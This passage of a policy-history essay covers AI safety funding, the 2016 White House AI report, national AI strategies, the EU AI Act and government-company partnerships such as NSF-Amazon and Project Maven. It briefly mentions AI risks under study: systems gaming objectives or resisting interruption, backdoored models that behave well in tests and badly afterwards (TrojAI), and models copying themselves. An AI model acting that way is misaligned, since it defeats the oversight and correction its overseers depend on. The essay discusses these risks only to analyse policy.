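A short-staffed funder can more easily support technical research, which was already established in universities. According to Dewey, Open Philanthropy was making grants to professors, planning fellowships for PhD students, and supporting workshops at conferences that machine-learning researchers already attended. Its grants for strategy were "pretty scattered and experimental", and went to a mix of recipients to see who would be productive.

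Progress in technical work was also easier to measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a 2017 interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a mathematical model that Max Dalton built at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dalton wanted to estimate how much extra money and people would advance different kinds of safety research. The model suited technical projects best because their results are clearer. A better method of training a system produces a safer system. The effects of strategy research were difficult to quantify, however important they might be. Dewey also found it difficult to measure effects on the long-term future, and planned to track the growth of the two fields instead. This difficulty must have made strategy research harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that funders neglected strategy for that reason.

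People who wanted to work on AI policy had no obvious way to enter the field. In his AI Impacts post, Farquhar suggested setting up a master's or PhD course at an existing university, and warned that without more non-technical work, policymakers might lack guidance on long-run strategy. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy answered career questions in an appendix to Brundage's guide. When asked to name three people who could supervise a PhD in AI policy, he could recommend only Dafoe.

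Newcomers also had trouble finding out what researchers in the field thought. There was no textbook, and some of the latest work circulated only privately among researchers. Brundage advised people to read what they could and then write to the researchers. Wiblin said he often met very capable people who wanted to contribute, but few groups were hiring. Brundage replied that technical safety had been in the same position about three years earlier, when worries about jobs deterred some graduate students, and that jobs had since appeared.

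Flynn faced this problem as a recruiter. The Future of Humanity Institute needed to fill four administrative and managerial posts within a few months, and other organisations had similar shortages. Without managers, they could not build research groups to take in the talented people who applied. One of Flynn's reviewers pointed out a vicious circle in which the field badly needed new institutions but could not know which ones to build until it had answered more of the basic questions.

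He concluded that most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, would not be able to contribute directly for some time. He advised them to build skills, get into influential positions and be ready to mobilise quickly. The advice was honest, but it probably put some people off. One reader wrote that the essay had drawn attention to an important problem and then discouraged people from helping with it. The reader suggested testing for talent instead, by setting a short essay question that needed disentangling and inviting anyone to answer it.

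The shortage was also partly a result of choices. Open Philanthropy could have hired earlier, and somebody could have set up the course that Farquhar suggested. The vicious circle was also weaker than it looked. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money, even though the basic questions of strategy were still unanswered. But that is only one case, and the center's founder, Matheny, had government experience that few people in the field could match.

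The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. It received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years before, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from about 2025.

### Later judgements from inside the field

Flynn's essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", but he gave no reason with the label. A reader asked in 2020 whether the situation had changed, and got no answer on the page. The label may mean that Flynn came to reject the argument for waiting, or only that his careers advice was out of date.

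Brundage's later career fits the advice he gave in 2017. His guide said that advocacy might eventually become critical, but that it would probably be years before putting long-term policy into practice mattered as much as research. He later worked at OpenAI, leaving in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said that he would focus on policy research and advocacy, because AI was unlikely to be as safe and beneficial as possible without a concerted effort. By then his research interests included the regulation of the most advanced AI. He seems to have treated holding back from policy as temporary, and to have changed his work when he thought that period was over.

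Katja Grace was more critical in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Many people worried about advanced AI had dismissed slowing it down as impossible or not worth discussing. Grace replied that societies had held back plenty of technologies that somebody wanted, including human cloning and some kinds of geoengineering, and that her colleagues had given up on the idea without examining it properly. Her criticism also applies to Flynn's essay. He proposed waiting until the strategic picture was clear, but slower development would have given researchers more time to clarify it.

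Others soon changed course. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and MIRI turned to policy in 2024. These changes don't show that restraint was a mistake in 2017, because ChatGPT had since made AI a political issue. Both organisations could expect a hearing that they would not have had then. They also had far less reason to worry about drawing attention to AI, since it was already widely discussed.

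Some people in AI governance now complain that the field still does too much research and too little else. They say most of the research is very abstract and rarely comments on any particular law or regulation. They argue that a field should have a great many people working directly on AI developers' incentives before it funds specialists several steps removed from that work. Flynn had expected nearly the reverse, that a little progress by a few abstract thinkers would create work for dozens or hundreds of others. The field did grow after 2017, but if the complaint is right, many of the people who joined are still doing the abstract research that was supposed to come first.

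## What did governments plan for, and why was advanced AI left out?

Between 2016 and the end of 2019, more than two dozen governments published plans for AI, mostly about research, skills and industry. They did so before the people worried about advanced AI had decided what to ask for. The White House was unusual because it considered advanced AI and gave reasons for setting it aside.

### The White House argument

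The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, set up a subcommittee on AI in May 2016. The subcommittee drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments for its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the council published that October. The report covers driverless cars, drones, jobs, weapons, bias and much else. On general AI, the council argued roughly as follows.

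The council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" over the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative risks, it said, was to address the milder risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

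The claim about timing was too confident for the evidence the council cited. In a cover letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But the council also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. It would be odd to think human-level AI very unlikely by 2036 but as likely as not by 2040. Respondents to Katja Grace and colleagues' survey gave it a roughly 25 percent chance in the next two decades, which is also well above "very unlikely", though those results came out too late for the council to use.

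The council's footnotes also give good reasons to distrust any forecast of this kind. One review had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The council stressed the history of excessive optimism, such as Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, when it actually took 40 years. That history is a fair reason to doubt promises of general AI soon, but if long-range forecasts are little better than guesses, so is a forecast that general AI is decades away. The council itself noted that progress since about 2010 had surprised experts.

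The claim about identical policies matters more, because if it is true, the date hardly matters. It is plausible for some policies. An agency that hires engineers who understand machine learning, or that learns how to test unpredictable software, will be better prepared for both driverless cars and advanced AI.

Other policies make sense only if the fears have a reasonable chance of being right. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written about superintelligence since 2002, proposed one in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He wanted the government to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems, much as it tracks nuclear, biological and chemical weapons around the world, and to give the public a right to know what advanced systems are for and how they work. Tracking ordinary software, such as translation tools, would not justify an intelligence programme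 like that. A government that took the fears seriously might also open talks with rival countries early, since arms agreements tend to take years, or reserve part of its research budget for safety.

The same problem affects the council's recommendation to steadily increase public and private spending on AI research. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is mostly good if advanced AI is harmless or very remote, but if it is dangerous, faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, and a government would have to weigh that against the benefits.

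The two claims also depend on each other. Governments can fairly safely leave advanced AI out of their plans for the next few years if it is 50 years away, but not if it might be 15 years away and the necessary laws, treaties and research would take ten. So doubts about the timing are also reasons to doubt that the right policies were the same.

The council also drew a weaker conclusion, that superintelligence should not be the "main driver" of AI policy but that prudence called for some attention to it. Few people would have objected to that in 2016, even among those who worried about superintelligence. But a risk can deserve a budget, a few staff and a plan even if it is far from being the main driver of policy.

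### Watching for milestones

The council did devote three of its 23 recommendations to monitoring AI. It said the subcommittee should follow progress towards milestones and report regularly to senior officials, the government should watch progress in other countries, and companies should tell the government how AI was advancing and whether they expected to reach any milestones soon.

Officials had asked researchers at the workshops which milestones would show that general AI was getting close. Some suggested a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others said one method would begin to do work that had previously needed several. The most common technical answer was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a program trained to translate English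 into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much faster than it otherwise would.

Barack Obama also liked the idea, telling *Wired* in an interview MIRI quoted that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would indicate general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, a later generation could work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats.

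The milestones were quite well chosen. By 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write verse without separate training for each task. This was substantial progress towards the second and third milestones, though household robots were still far from meeting the first. An official who tracked progress on the list would have had good reason to revise the 20-year estimate before ChatGPT appeared.

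The arrangements for monitoring progress were weak. Obama left office three months after the report came out, so Donald Trump's officials had to decide whether to continue. Companies had no legal duty to report anything. The council had also foreseen that commercial competition might make laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow, but its only remedy was to ask for their cooperation.

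The recommendations on safety were similarly mild. The council described the cleaning-robot examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at length, and the paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. But in none of its 23 recommendations did the council specifically ask the government to fund research on controlling very capable AI. In the nearest one, it called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering. A separate federal research plan, published at the same time, included safety among its seven strategies. On jobs, the council asked for a further report with policy proposals by the end of the year.

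Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh University, approved of this treatment of advanced AI. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the council "wisely ignores" the prospect of machines overtaking people, and that progress towards general AI had been disappointing and showed no sign of improving in the foreseeable future. He was more concerned that the council had left the hard questions about employment and autonomous weapons to later reports. He also wanted the government to explain the difference between narrow and general AI to the public, because people naturally assume that a machine that excels at the board game Go can at least drive a car.

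### What the public told the White House

MIRI published a selection of the 161 comments, chosen for their discussion of safety and long-term outcomes. The selected comments help explain why the council was so relaxed.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for the field, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not hold research back. But it also called safety research urgent and proposed a discipline of AI safety engineering, much like the one the council later recommended. It said government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Its example was high-speed financial trading, where firms were already competing to make decisions faster.

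The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" because it thought they depended on machines becoming sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and that officials should avoid alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify.

The Chamber was rebutting an argument that safety researchers did not make. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained in his own submission that they worried a system might effectively pursue goals that were not quite what its designers intended, not that machines would gain consciousness and rebel. The boat-racing program that learned to drive in circles did not need a will of its own. The Niskanen Center's point about quantification is stronger, because nobody could put a well-founded number on the risk. However, the council relied on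 an estimate of when general AI would arrive, even though that date could not be given a well-founded number either.

One might expect the organisations most worried about advanced AI to have asked for more than the council gave them. In MIRI's selection, they mostly asked for technical research. Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, listed four topics that he considered "shovel ready":

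- how to supervise a learning system when people can give it little or no feedback;
- how to stop it from resisting interruption;
- how to prevent it from gaming its objective;
- how it could work out what people want without being told directly.

The Future of Life Institute also asked for more research money, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public funding could help researchers start work early on systems that learn their users' values. Soares recommended against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and its near-term benefits were so large. In the long run, he wanted policymakers to encourage developers to avoid a race by working together, perhaps through projects involving several countries and companies. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, in one of the gloomiest comments, wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences"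 and called for long-term work on its ethics.

MIRI later called the report's policy recommendations on general AI reasonable, so it is hard to say that the White House rejected good advice. Officials in Washington also encountered the restraint that Flynn and Karnofsky recommended to their colleagues. Sceptics told them that the risk was imaginary, and people who believed in the risk told them that the remedy was research. Some other commenters may have asked for stronger measures, since MIRI quoted only a small share of the 161 comments. But if MIRI itself did not want regulation, the council would have needed another reason to propose it.

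### National AI strategies

Canada announced the first fully funded national AI strategy in March 2017, with C$125 million for research and training. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that ran it, later surveyed governments' AI strategies. Its first survey, *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), counted 18 countries that had announced strategies of various kinds since Canada's. Its second, of the same title (Kung, 2020), used a stricter definition that left out drafts, interim documents and chapters of broader digital plans. By that standard, there were 12 strategies at the time of the first survey and 27 at the end of 2019, from 26 countries and the European Union. Norway's brought the total to 28 by the end of January 2020. Another 18 countries were working on a strategy, and all 15 of the world's largest economies had either published one or started on one.

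Kung sorted the strategies' contents into eight areas: research, training and attracting AI specialists, skills for the wider workforce, help for industry, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, the use of AI in government, and inclusion. For each area, a strategy scored 1 if it only acknowledged the subject, 2 or 3 if it set broad goals, and 4 or 5 if it named specific measures, possibly with funding. Governments were most specific about data, specialists and industry, and least specific about inclusion and their own use of AI. Ethics fell in between, and governments usually planned a committee to write standards or research on making AI's decisions easier to explain.

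Safety was not one of the eight areas, which suggests that it was not prominent enough to need its own heading in a survey meant to give policymakers a toolkit of possible measures. The omission doesn't prove that governments ignored safety, because Kung chose the categories and would probably have counted any discussion of it under ethics.

Most strategies had economic aims. Dutton linked the interest in AI to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that it could add 1.2 percent to economic growth. Kung wrote that countries wanted to use AI to drive growth and remain competitive with their peers, and the OECD also found that national initiatives generally aimed at productivity and competitiveness. Germany intended to spend €3 billion by 2025, and the EU planned to spend at least €1 billion a year on research alone. But of the 16 strategies published after CIFAR's first survey, only eight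 were fully or partly funded, and Malta's €6 million covered just a few measures. Kung did not assess how far governments had carried out their plans.

Jessica Newman looked at security more directly in *Toward AI Security*, which UC Berkeley published in February 2019. She analysed policies from ten countries, including the United States, China, India and France. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, she found that only half of the governments discussed the need for AI that could withstand cyberattacks, and that two mentioned online disinformation and manipulation. She recommended that governments make research grants conditional on safety and robustness, and write guidelines for the AI systems they buy.

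Newman's findings weaken the White House argument. The council had said that governments would learn to handle long-term risks by dealing with present ones, such as security risks. More than two years later, half of these ten governments had not discussed protecting AI from hackers in their strategies, although hacking was a familiar danger that nobody dismissed as science fiction. So scepticism about superintelligence cannot fully explain why advanced AI was missing. Many governments gave risk of any kind much less thought than growth.

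### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. By 2025, it was to have laws, ethical norms and an initial ability to assess and control AI's safety. The plan calls for an early-warning system, standard tests of AI systems for risk and unpredictability, and international work on "robot alienation". Nobody outside the drafting group seems to have been sure what this phrase meant. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, discussed it in a comment on fortyeridania's forum post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). He guessed that it referred to robots developing values unlike ours, while another reader had heard that it might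 refer to people losing their jobs to robots. He also pointed out that Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, so the translator's choice of English word can make the plan seem more or less concerned with accidents. The stated long-term concern was AI's effect on social ethics, and the plan doesn't clearly describe people losing control of a very capable system.

The EU's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, from December 2018, was mainly about investment, specialists and data, and it urged member states to publish their own strategies by mid-2019. Four months later, an EU-appointed expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The group's seven requirements include human oversight and technical robustness and safety (Kung). Both would matter a great deal for advanced AI, but the group wrote them with ordinary systems in mind. The guidelines also contain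 a short passage on longer-term concerns, which recommends reassessing them regularly. A footnote gives general AI and superintelligence as possible examples and adds that many people think them unrealistic.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) came out on the same day as the White House report. The Future of Humanity Institute and three similar groups had sent the committee evidence, and the institute says its researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt was among the experts the committee cited. The committee's main governance proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the technology, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *Back to the future* (2016). The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, said it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulation but vital to begin careful scrutiny, according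 to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The government never created the commission, though it later set up an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In April 2018, the House of Lords published a longer report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which proposed a code of five ethical principles and was mostly about narrow AI.

### Was regulation bound to come late?

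Legal scholars call it the "pacing problem" when a technology changes faster than legislatures, courts and regulators can respond. A law has to be drafted, opened to consultation, negotiated and voted on, and companies usually get time to comply. By the time they must comply, the law may describe a technology that people have stopped using.

This partly explains why lawmakers later had trouble with AI. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, such as recruitment or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while negotiators were still working on the text, and they had to add rules for such models.

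The pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind technology, does not explain why governments left advanced AI out of their plans in the 2010s. They produced 27 strategies in less than three years, which is fast for governments. A strategy is also much easier to write than a law, and adding a chapter on advanced AI would not have required a vote in parliament. China's government set industrial targets 13 years ahead, so slow legislation can't have stopped it, or any other government, from looking equally far ahead at the risks.

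David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have foreseen all the effects of mass motoring, and once cities had spread out along roads, it was very hard to reduce people's dependence on cars.

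The dilemma describes the debate of the 2010s well. Mathias's "too soon", Flynn's tangled questions and Soares's warning against broad regulation all reflect the lack of knowledge in the early stage. Newman addressed the later stage, writing that technological and institutional "lock-in" would make international coordination harder the longer governments waited.

But governments knew just as little about the benefits. In 2017, nobody knew how large China's AI industry would be in 2030, or whether AI would raise economic growth by 1.2 percent or not at all. Governments spent money based on these guesses, yet they treated uncertainty about serious harm as a reason to do very little. The Collingridge dilemma cannot explain that difference, because it applies equally to benefits and harms.

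Competition probably explains much of why governments left advanced AI out of their plans. China's planners called AI "a new focus of international competition", and Kung found that governments were writing strategies to keep up with one another. A country that gets ahead in AI expects to keep most of the jobs, tax revenue and military advantage, whereas the benefits of preventing a global disaster go to everyone, including countries that did nothing to help. A government in the 2010s could also go without a plan for superintelligence and not risk falling behind its rivals.

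Industrial policy is also easier to undo than regulation. If a research centre fails, the government has wasted some money, but a badly designed rule might drive an industry abroad. This is a reasonable argument for caution about regulation, but not about monitoring, research or hiring experts. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct easily and technologies that stayed controllable, and he did not recommend waiting for certainty. The White House proposal to watch for milestones fit this approach because it was cheap and reversible.

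Expert advice seems to me too important to overlook in favour of a broader theory of why the United States left advanced AI out of its plans in 2016. The council cited expert opinion as its reason, and even the worried experts did not ask for regulation.

Competition fits the later strategies better, since most of them made no argument about advanced AI. Both explanations are inferences from what governments published, and interviews with the officials involved would be better evidence.

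### Rules and forecasts in 2026

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, now covers some of what the plans of the 2010s left out. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses this kind of risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that only very large and expensive models reach. The Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

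The Act's preamble lists risks such as models copying themselves or training other models, and the difficulty of controlling models that do not act as people intend. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already studying these risks in 2016. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing an accompanying code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of loss of control.

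Lawmakers now also require some of the reporting that the White House could only request. *Scaling Securely*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. The EU code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now cover the risks of that internal use. A regulator in 2026 is therefore more likely than the council's subcommittee was to hear about a milestone before the public does.

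There may be little time left to use that information. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The White House had thought much less capable AI very unlikely before 2036. It had also put the range of expert opinion on general AI at "2030 to centuries from now", so the new forecast is earlier than any date in that range.

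Lifland and colleagues' forecasts call for some caution because they changed their minds quickly. They relied heavily on an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a boost from AI by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. But the comparison with 2016 does not depend on this revision, because in August Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, already gave even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. The forecasts could be wrong by eight years and still fall within the period that the White House had ruled out.

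Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Act came into force 40 months after it was proposed, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On the same schedule, a law proposed in December 2026 would come into force in April 2030.

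## What did governments and companies do together?

Agreements with companies can take effect much faster than laws and can cover matters that nobody yet knows how to legislate on. Governments made many such agreements with AI companies in the late 2010s. The best-known were about economic growth, defence, health care or fairness, and none of these gave a government a way to check how safe a company's most capable systems were.

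### What a partnership on safety could have supplied

Companies had the most capable models and many of the people who understood them, while governments had public money, legal powers and secret knowledge about weapons.

In 2016 the White House could only ask companies about their progress and had no way to check their answers. With access to unreleased models, officials could have measured that progress themselves.

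Governments and companies could also have tested models together. Some tests require secret information. For example, only someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon can judge whether a model's advice on building one is useful, and most engineers at AI companies can't lawfully see that information. Shared tests would also have let officials compare different companies' models.

Companies tend to spend less on safety research than would be best for everyone, because their competitors also benefit from published results, such as a method to stop programs from gaming their objectives. A shared fund is a common remedy, and joint funding would have eased the problem here.

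Somebody could also have collected reports of AI accidents and near misses. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. AI companies had nothing like this in the 2010s. A company that admitted a failure risked bad publicity, and its competitors could learn from the mistake without making it themselves.

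The best AI systems of 2017 played Go or translated sentences, and government testers would probably have found nothing alarming in them. That was a good reason not to spend much on testing, but an earlier start would have given governments time to recruit testers, agree terms with companies and work out which tests were informative. The governments that began in 2023 had to do all of this while models were improving quickly.

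### The US research plan of 2019

In June 2019 the National Science and Technology Council updated the research plan it had published alongside its 2016 report. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) kept all seven original strategies, including the fourth, on the safety and security of AI systems, and added an eighth, to expand public-private partnerships "to accelerate advances in AI".

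Strategy 4 takes up four pages, about a tenth of the plan. The part that the council wrote in 2019 is mostly about attacks on AI systems. Researchers had shown that people could fool these systems with subtly altered inputs, corrupt their training data, and extract private information from them. The council admitted that solutions "remain elusive" and pointed to three new research programmes run by the Pentagon and the intelligence services. One of them, TrojAI, aimed to detect systems that someone had altered to behave normally until they met a hidden trigger. This was also relevant to advanced AI, since safety researchers later worried about language models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

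The passage closest to MIRI's concerns dates from 2016, and the council left it unchanged. In fewer than 100 words, it says that AI systems may one day rewrite their own software, and it calls for research on keeping such systems to their designers' goals, confining them during evaluation, and teaching them what their users value. A footnote nearby cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of ways to respond to catastrophic risk from general AI. The council thus endorsed much of the technical safety agenda, but it added nothing on the subject even though the field had grown a great deal in three years.

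Strategy 8 takes up three pages and mentions safety once, where the council wrote that partnerships could help develop AI systems that are fair, transparent and accountable, "as well as safe and secure". The council described four kinds of partnership: individual research projects, joint programmes of basic research, shared research facilities and data, and training. It wanted them mainly for faster technical progress and economic growth. Its examples included a Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology, a Homeland Security programme that invests in start-ups, and research that the government's National Science Foundation funded with the Partnership on AI, which had no government members at its founding.

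The council said the plan covered only research and made no recommendations about policy or regulation, so it would be unfair to criticise the plan for leaving out inspections or reporting duties. But shared funding for safety research and shared facilities for testing models would have fitted within its scope, and all four kinds of partnership could have served safety as easily as growth.

The public consultation helps to explain the emphasis. The government received nearly 50 responses, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, later obtained notes on 42 of them under freedom of information law. The notes, EPIC's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), list nine main themes, with public-private collaboration first and safety absent.

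Several companies wanted government money or contracts. Anduril, a defence start-up, proposed large contracts for talented firms, Hewlett Packard Enterprise asked for tax incentives, and Microsoft wanted more research partnerships. The Niskanen Center, which had mocked doomsday scenarios in 2016, also asked for an eighth strategy, but one for removing legal barriers to AI.

A few respondents asked for more on safety. OpenAI wanted the government to prioritise investment in safety research. EPIC proposed requiring the shutdown of any system that people could no longer control. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wanted a lead agency for each of the plan's aims and regular checks on progress, which would have made Strategy 4 harder to ignore. The council set no specific research agendas for agencies in the final plan.

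In November 2019 the White House published a progress report on federal AI research since 2016, covering 23 agencies. The press release, which appears in UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), lists safe and secure AI as one of five areas of progress. The three key messages of the official summary, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, are that federal investment was broad, the country gained from having many agencies involved, and their research had produced breakthroughs. The summary gives no figure for spending on safety. MeriTalk highlighted the examples of a large Pentagon research campaign, farming and help for emergency workers.

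It is therefore hard to say how much the government spent on AI safety in these years. Judging by the programmes it mentioned, most of the work was about protecting ordinary systems from attackers. The White House likewise emphasised cybersecurity when it explained "robust and safe AI" on a web page about AI and American values.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

The same White House page mentioned a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large share of American university research. In March 2019 the two announced a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The NSF's first call for proposals, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, offered $7.6 million in six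 to nine grants of between $750,000 and $1.25 million.

The NSF tried to keep Amazon out of project selection by barring it from taking part in the review, observing it or seeing the proposals. Once the NSF had chosen the winners, Amazon paid its share through its own contracts or gifts. Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the academics asked, but the academics did not have to take the advice.

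Critics thought these safeguards were too weak. Researchers at MIT had found that Amazon's image-recognition software, Rekognition, often misjudged the sex of people with darker skin, a finding that Amazon disputed. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that the programme let Amazon benefit from the prestige of the NSF's peer review. He thought Amazon was right to work with researchers on a problem it had made worse, but said it should "just give money to the National Science Foundation".

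Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, went further in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Benkler, 2019), a comment in *Nature*. He argued that companies had gained too much power to decide how researchers study their effects on society. Public research is supposed to counterbalance industry-funded research, and Benkler thought the NSF had weakened it by lending Amazon its reputation. He calculated that the $7.6 million, only part of which came from Amazon, equalled 0.03 percent of the company's research and development spending in 2018. He acknowledged that Amazon had no say in the reviews, but thought its contracts and technical help would still let it promote the projects that suited it.

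This was a reasonable worry, but Benkler wrote before the NSF had received any proposals, so he had no example of such influence. The NSF announced the first ten awards in March 2020 (Wright, 2020, *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*). In 2022, the programme's third year, another 13 projects shared up to $9.5 million, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF and Amazon continue collaboration that strengthens and supports fairness*. One studied software that predicts which young offenders will commit more crimes, and another studied fair auctions and pricing, which is close to Amazon's own business. These don't look like projects Amazon would have chosen to protect itself, but a list of winners can't show which questions researchers decided not to ask.

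The programme's purpose was a bigger limitation. The NSF wrote in its call for proposals that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That is a good aim if the systems deserve acceptance, but researchers might find that one doesn't. Amazon could offer researchers software and computing power, but the call did not require it to open Rekognition or any other product to them. Benkler wanted governments to demand that companies put their data in protected databases for independent, publicly funded researchers, which would have given outsiders much more power to check what companies were doing.

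The partnership supplied only one of the four things a safety partnership could have, shared research money, and spent it on fairness. Its first call for proposals alone offered more than the $5.66 million that Farquhar had expected the whole technical AI safety field to spend in 2017. A similar programme for safety would have made a considerable difference, and the NSF already had the procedures to run one. In 2023 it announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation as partners instead of an AI company.

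### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage. The work was part of Project Maven, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, as The Intercept (2018) reported, and had tried to hide its involvement by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia.

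Employees found out anyway, and in April 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She also said that Google would not pursue similar contracts, according to a staff email quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). A few days later, Google published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

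Maven gave a government access to a leading company's AI, but as a customer. A customer can learn whether a tool does the job it was bought for without learning what the developer's unreleased systems can do or how they fail. The Pentagon wanted to look through video faster, and neither side intended the contract as a way to study risks from AI.

Some staff would have objected to any work on drones, but Google's attempt to conceal the contract gave the others a reason to distrust management. The episode might also have made a partnership on safety harder to arrange. If Google had offered American officials early access to its models in 2019, some employees would probably have seen it as a way back into military work. This is speculation, since no such offer seems to have been under discussion.

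Google's employees ended its part in Maven, which nobody outside the company could have done, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google later dropped its promise about weapons from its principles, in February 2025, and signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company's employees now appeared to have much less leverage.

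### DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital

DeepMind also had a well-known partnership with the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust that runs a large London hospital. The trust made an agreement with Google on 30 September 2015. It allowed DeepMind to process partial records of about 1.6 million patients, according to The National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection* (2017). DeepMind and the hospital were testing an app to warn doctors when a patient was developing acute kidney injury, a sudden and dangerous loss of kidney function.

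On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law. *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO's statement, said that the trust had not adequately informed patients about the use of their data. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO also found that the trust had not shown that it needed to hand over 1.6 million records to test an app, and that its agreement with DeepMind did too little to keep the data to a minimum and limit what DeepMind could do with it. Patients had also been told too little to use their legal right to object.

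The regulator did not fine the trust. ICO asked it to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
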